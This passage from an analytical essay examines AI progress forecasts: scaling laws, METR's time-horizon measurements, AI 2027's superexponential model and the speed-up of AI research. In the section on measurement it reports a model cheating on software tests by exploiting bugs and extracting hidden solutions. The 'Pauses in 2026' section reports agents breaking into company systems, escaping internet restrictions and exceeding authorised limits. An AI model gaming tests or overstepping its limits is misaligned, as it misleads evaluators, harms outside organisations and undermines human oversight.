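Both the formula and the theory imply that the curve will flatten under certain conditions. The most basic limit is the floor, *E*, which no model can get below on the same kind of text, but a shortage of text would matter sooner. If developers kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and added weights without limit, the published formula would give a loss of 1.85, only 0.08 lower than Chinchilla's. In Bahri and colleagues' theory, the loss approaches this kind of limit quickly. If the number of weights is fixed and text is already plentiful, ten times more text removes about 90% of the remaining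 gap. If the amount of text is fixed and weights are already plentiful, ten times more weights remove about two thirds of it.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with ten trillion weights would need about 216 trillion tokens. Developers who run short could reuse text or generate more with models, but the formula came from training runs that used almost all of their text only once. Training on different data may also change the exponents. Even in the original experiments, the best model size grew slightly more slowly at the largest amounts of compute than a power law implies.

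These conditions make the scaling formulas resemble Galileo's law of falling bodies, which holds on Earth because of the Earth's mass and radius. The formulas pass one test of a law that a mere trend would fail, because they support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted what Gopher's computing power would have achieved with fewer weights and more text, then trained Chinchilla to test the prediction. But the formulas' constants depend on the kind of data and training. Annual progress in AI is more clearly a trend, because it also depends on how much companies spend and what researchers invent.

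The pattern recurs widely, which gives the fixed-law view some support. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 for computing power when they leave out the floor. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the 2022 formula to models that refine many words at once instead of writing them in order. The exponents are similar, though these models need between 2.2 and 6.7 times as much text for the same budget. On this view, the corrections of 2022 and 2024 fixed measurement errors, as Laplace's work on Jupiter and Saturn corrected Halley's tables, and the way networks learn never changed.

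The formulas do not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, and they cover only the training methods that researchers have already tried. Someone who holds the open view can accept all of the above and point to these omissions. They limit forecasting, but they do not show that the laws governing training have gaps. Each training run is a computer program whose rules, data and random numbers determine its weights, including the weights behind an ability that nobody expected.

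## AI time horizons

A developer who can forecast a language model's loss cannot tell from it how much work the model will be able to do. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tries to measure how much work AI systems can do by comparing them with people who attempt the same tasks. Its chart of the results is probably the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and many forecasts extend its trend line.

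METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times without human help. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

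A more capable system has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half, which works out as 2^(*α*/*β*). For a system with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

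The same system's 80% horizon is only about 2.4 hours.

A 12-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

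METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It uses an exponential curve because a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted its original data much worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve because the growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data cannot show where a ceiling would be.

### Longer tasks

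By spring 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It had already doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of its 228 tasks (METR 2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

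Cheating made measurement even harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts, and METR trusted neither figure. The gap between them is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of growth even at 89 days per doubling.

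METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

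The models did worse on work that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

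These results show how good the models' judgment is. A forecaster also needs to know how fast it is improving, and one round of tests cannot show that.

### Two years from twelve hours

Suppose someone extends the trend for two years from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, close to METR's first estimate, it doubles 3.5 times and reaches about 140 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work. If it doubles every 89 days, it doubles 8.2 times and reaches about 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

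The table also starts from the two ends of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 60 hours | 140 hours | 760 hours |
| 3.6 months | 510 hours | 1,200 hours | 6,700 hours |
| 89 days | 1,500 hours | 3,500 hours | 19,000 hours |

The choice of doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of 25, and the choice of starting value changes it by a factor of 13. Errors in the starting value have less effect on forecast dates. If the true horizon were a tenth of METR's estimate, a forecast that assumed a doubling every 3.6 months would be only a year too early.

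GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, allows an early check. Seven months after the February estimate, the time horizon would be about 24 hours on the slow line and about 62 on the fast one, with a 40-hour working week in between. The check favours the faster rates only weakly, because the February estimate was very uncertain and METR has changed its tasks since then.

Experts have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR expected the best systems to have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that February's results had already made this forecast implausibly low.

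*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason for the faster growth since 2024 and a reason to expect it to end. Developers were rapidly increasing the share of their computing budgets spent on reinforcement learning, which had started very small. Once that share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the essay predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet. The explanation is still more useful than the trend line alone, because forecasters can track the share spent on reinforcement learning.

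### What the hours measure

The horizon is a statistical estimate, so its value depends partly on the formula METR chose. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data.

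They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their formula also predicted success better than METR's on tasks they had left out when fitting it. Most of the improvement was for systems from around the time of GPT-4, and the two methods nearly agree about the strongest recent ones.

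Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated each system's ability without converting it to hours, and after rescaling, the results nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in hours are misleading.

Their result matters more for forecasts, because longer tasks may not follow the same relation. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a small gain in ability will raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon may stall even while ability keeps growing at its old rate. METR's chart from 2019 to 2026 cannot show which will happen.

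Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. The models fitted about equally well and agreed about the past, but they forecast widely different dates, much as two formulas can both produce 2, 4, 8 and 16 and then give different next numbers.

METR (2026) tested some of these choices and found that its results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling, or about five weeks of growth at the latest rate. The 80% horizons deserve less trust. METR (2026) acknowledges that it does not estimate them independently, because its formula has too few adjustable numbers to fit the top and the middle of the curve separately.

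The formula also doesn't explain why systems fail on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests a simple alternative on mathematical programming puzzles. In this alternative, the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs, as it would if a system were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The two formulas rank the systems almost identically, so the rankings cannot show whether mistakes accumulate this way.

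Other critics object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores them, that none involves working with anyone else, and that mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar, since unreliability is these systems' main problem. METR accepts much of this. It warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

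Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to find anything of substance in the benchmark. A system that finishes a 12-hour programming task half the time can do something that earlier systems could not. But his criticism does weaken the inference from METR's tasks to whole jobs, and most of the interest in the forecasts is about whole jobs.

### Research inside AI companies

Google and OpenAI have published figures on how their own researchers use AI, which can be compared with METR's results on cleaner tasks. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates from these figures that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart gives 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

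Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while someone who knows the work may finish up to ten times faster. An expert's 16 minutes could therefore correspond to more than two and a half hours on METR's scale, which would still leave OpenAI's figure about three times lower than the extrapolation.

Naam also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly than the chart implies, and here the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimated success rates for its coding agents:

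| Human time for the research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam's claim of slow growth is about the 80% level between June and October. Both findings can be true if the agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. METR expects horizons at all levels of reliability to grow at similar rates, so if this difference persists in OpenAI's data, METR's expectation will have failed outside its own tasks.

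Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, which a single time horizon doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a different measure that METR has tried for open-ended research. It is based on a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and calculated the budget below which each model is a better investment than a person. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up the training by 1% and 1.5%,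 though stronger models have appeared since.

### Infinity after forty months

The most famous forecast built on METR's chart is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its own research and soon builds systems that far surpass humans. The accompanying timeline model gave considerable weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

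If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. All the doublings together take

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so after 40 months the horizon is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, like the one in the population formula of 1960. Starting from 12 hours, the curve compares with steady doubling as follows:

| Months | If each doubling takes 10% less time | If every doubling takes 4 months |
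|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 16.4 | 380 hours | 205 hours |
| 26.1 | 12,300 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 35.1 | 12.6 million hours | 5,300 hours |
| 40 | infinite | 12,300 hours |

An infinite horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. If a system could do any task that people can do, however long, no task length would bring its success below 50%, and its horizon would be infinite even though nothing physical would be. *AI 2027* makes this argument. It also argues that someone who can manage a project of several months needs few new skills to manage one twice as long, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the difficulty of tasks would level off as tasks get longer. That may happen, but no measurements yet cover tasks of that length.

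In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the model. One of his objections was that the superexponential formula makes the starting horizon almost irrelevant. A system that starts at 12 hours reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 22 months. A system that starts at 12 seconds takes 35 months. Its starting horizon is 3,600 times shorter, yet it is only 13 months behind, and both horizons become infinite on the same date. With steady doubling every four months, it would be almost four years behind.

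He also objected that the reasons given supported some acceleration eventually, but not this formula or a start date in the present. He found that the model fitted the record of earlier systems poorly when he ran it backwards. METR found that an exponential fitted its early data much better than a hyperbola, which also counts against the claim that superexponential growth was already visible, though not against its starting later.

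Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but still thought superexponential growth plausible for the reasons above. He also defended making forecasts from imperfect models, since people have to plan for AI somehow. That is reasonable, but it doesn't answer titotal's objection about the starting horizon, because a model whose result barely depends on what today's systems can do mostly reflects its authors' assumptions.

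A new model released in December 2025 put the full automation of coding a few years later than the previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved the dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. By then they had adopted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. These shifts in both directions within half a year suggest that the margins around any single date should be wide.

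### Two years of progress in one

The idea behind *AI 2027* is that AI speeds up AI research. METR staff tested this directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR published its report on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index, which combines many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential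 RSI in 2027* that without such models, the public record might show only a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace.

METR credited about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, rather than twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted.

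Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. In a summary reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thinks ideal.

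There is some reason to trust METR here, because it had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR applied the same standard to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated the polls as very weak evidence.

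The speed-up may still be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Imas and Garicano may be measuring different things from METR, but nobody can reconcile the two accounts while the main evidence is secret.

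Even a real doubling of the pace doesn't confirm the superexponential formula. If better tools made research twice as fast once, the horizon would keep doubling at a faster but steady rate. Under the formula, each generation of models must speed up development of the next by enough to shorten every later doubling. METR saw no obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

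Observers also drew opposite conclusions about *AI 2027* from the study. Mowshowitz says the measured speed-up came several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* could be right about how much AI helps researchers but wrong about how it helps. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and an assistant can save hours of work without finishing a long project alone.

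### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

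These dates conflict with METR's trend less than they seem. The survey's definition requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Software that finishes a year-long programming task half the time would fall far short of that. But the institute also says that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People who follow AI closely have underestimated it too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

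The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for expecting slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They argue that companies and public institutions will adopt AI at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, METR's horizon could rise steeply for years before AI changed most people's work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks in METR's update did not surprise him.

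Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals and government offices and weakest for AI companies, which can adopt their own tools at once. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. If AI speeds up AI research before other industries have changed much, slow adoption elsewhere will not limit how fast models improve. Their view would then depend on whether research also needs things AI cannot speed up, such as long experiments or judgment about which problems matter.

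### Pauses in 2026

Every forecast so far assumes that developers keep training new models, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models breached three organisations during tests.

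OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got round internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

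A short pause hardly changes the chart. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and all progress stops for two weeks, the horizon on any later date is about 8% lower than it would have been. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 is many times larger than that. A six-month stop would leave the horizon at less than a third of its expected value. Shelving a model also removes a point from the public chart, even if the company keeps using the model internally, so the public trend can slow while the company's research does not.

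Decisions can also change what researchers work on. OpenAI says that the working weeks its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew significantly faster after its response to the Hugging Face attack. METR's January estimate of the doubling time contained no information about this. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's formula for calculating horizons does not use release dates, so the exponential is a pattern that appears when someone plots the results against time.

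Someone who holds the fixed-law view can say that the physics of chips and the mathematics of training stayed the same throughout, and that the pauses changed a condition on which the trend depended. That supports a conditional forecast, the kind Popper allowed. For example, if spending, training methods and the type of task continue as they were from 2024 to 2026, the 50% horizon should be near 1,200 hours in February 2028. The fixed-law view does not support the same forecast without those conditions, because nobody has derived a doubling time of 3.6 months from any law.

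Someone who holds the open view can add that nobody in January could have predicted from METR's data that OpenAI would stop training in September, and that a horizon measured on tasks METR has already written is weak evidence about work nobody has yet thought of. A determinist can accept both points as limits on what forecasters know. Neither point is a reason to expect slower progress. People can also decide to spend more, and Cotra revised her forecast in 2026 because the models had improved faster than she expected.
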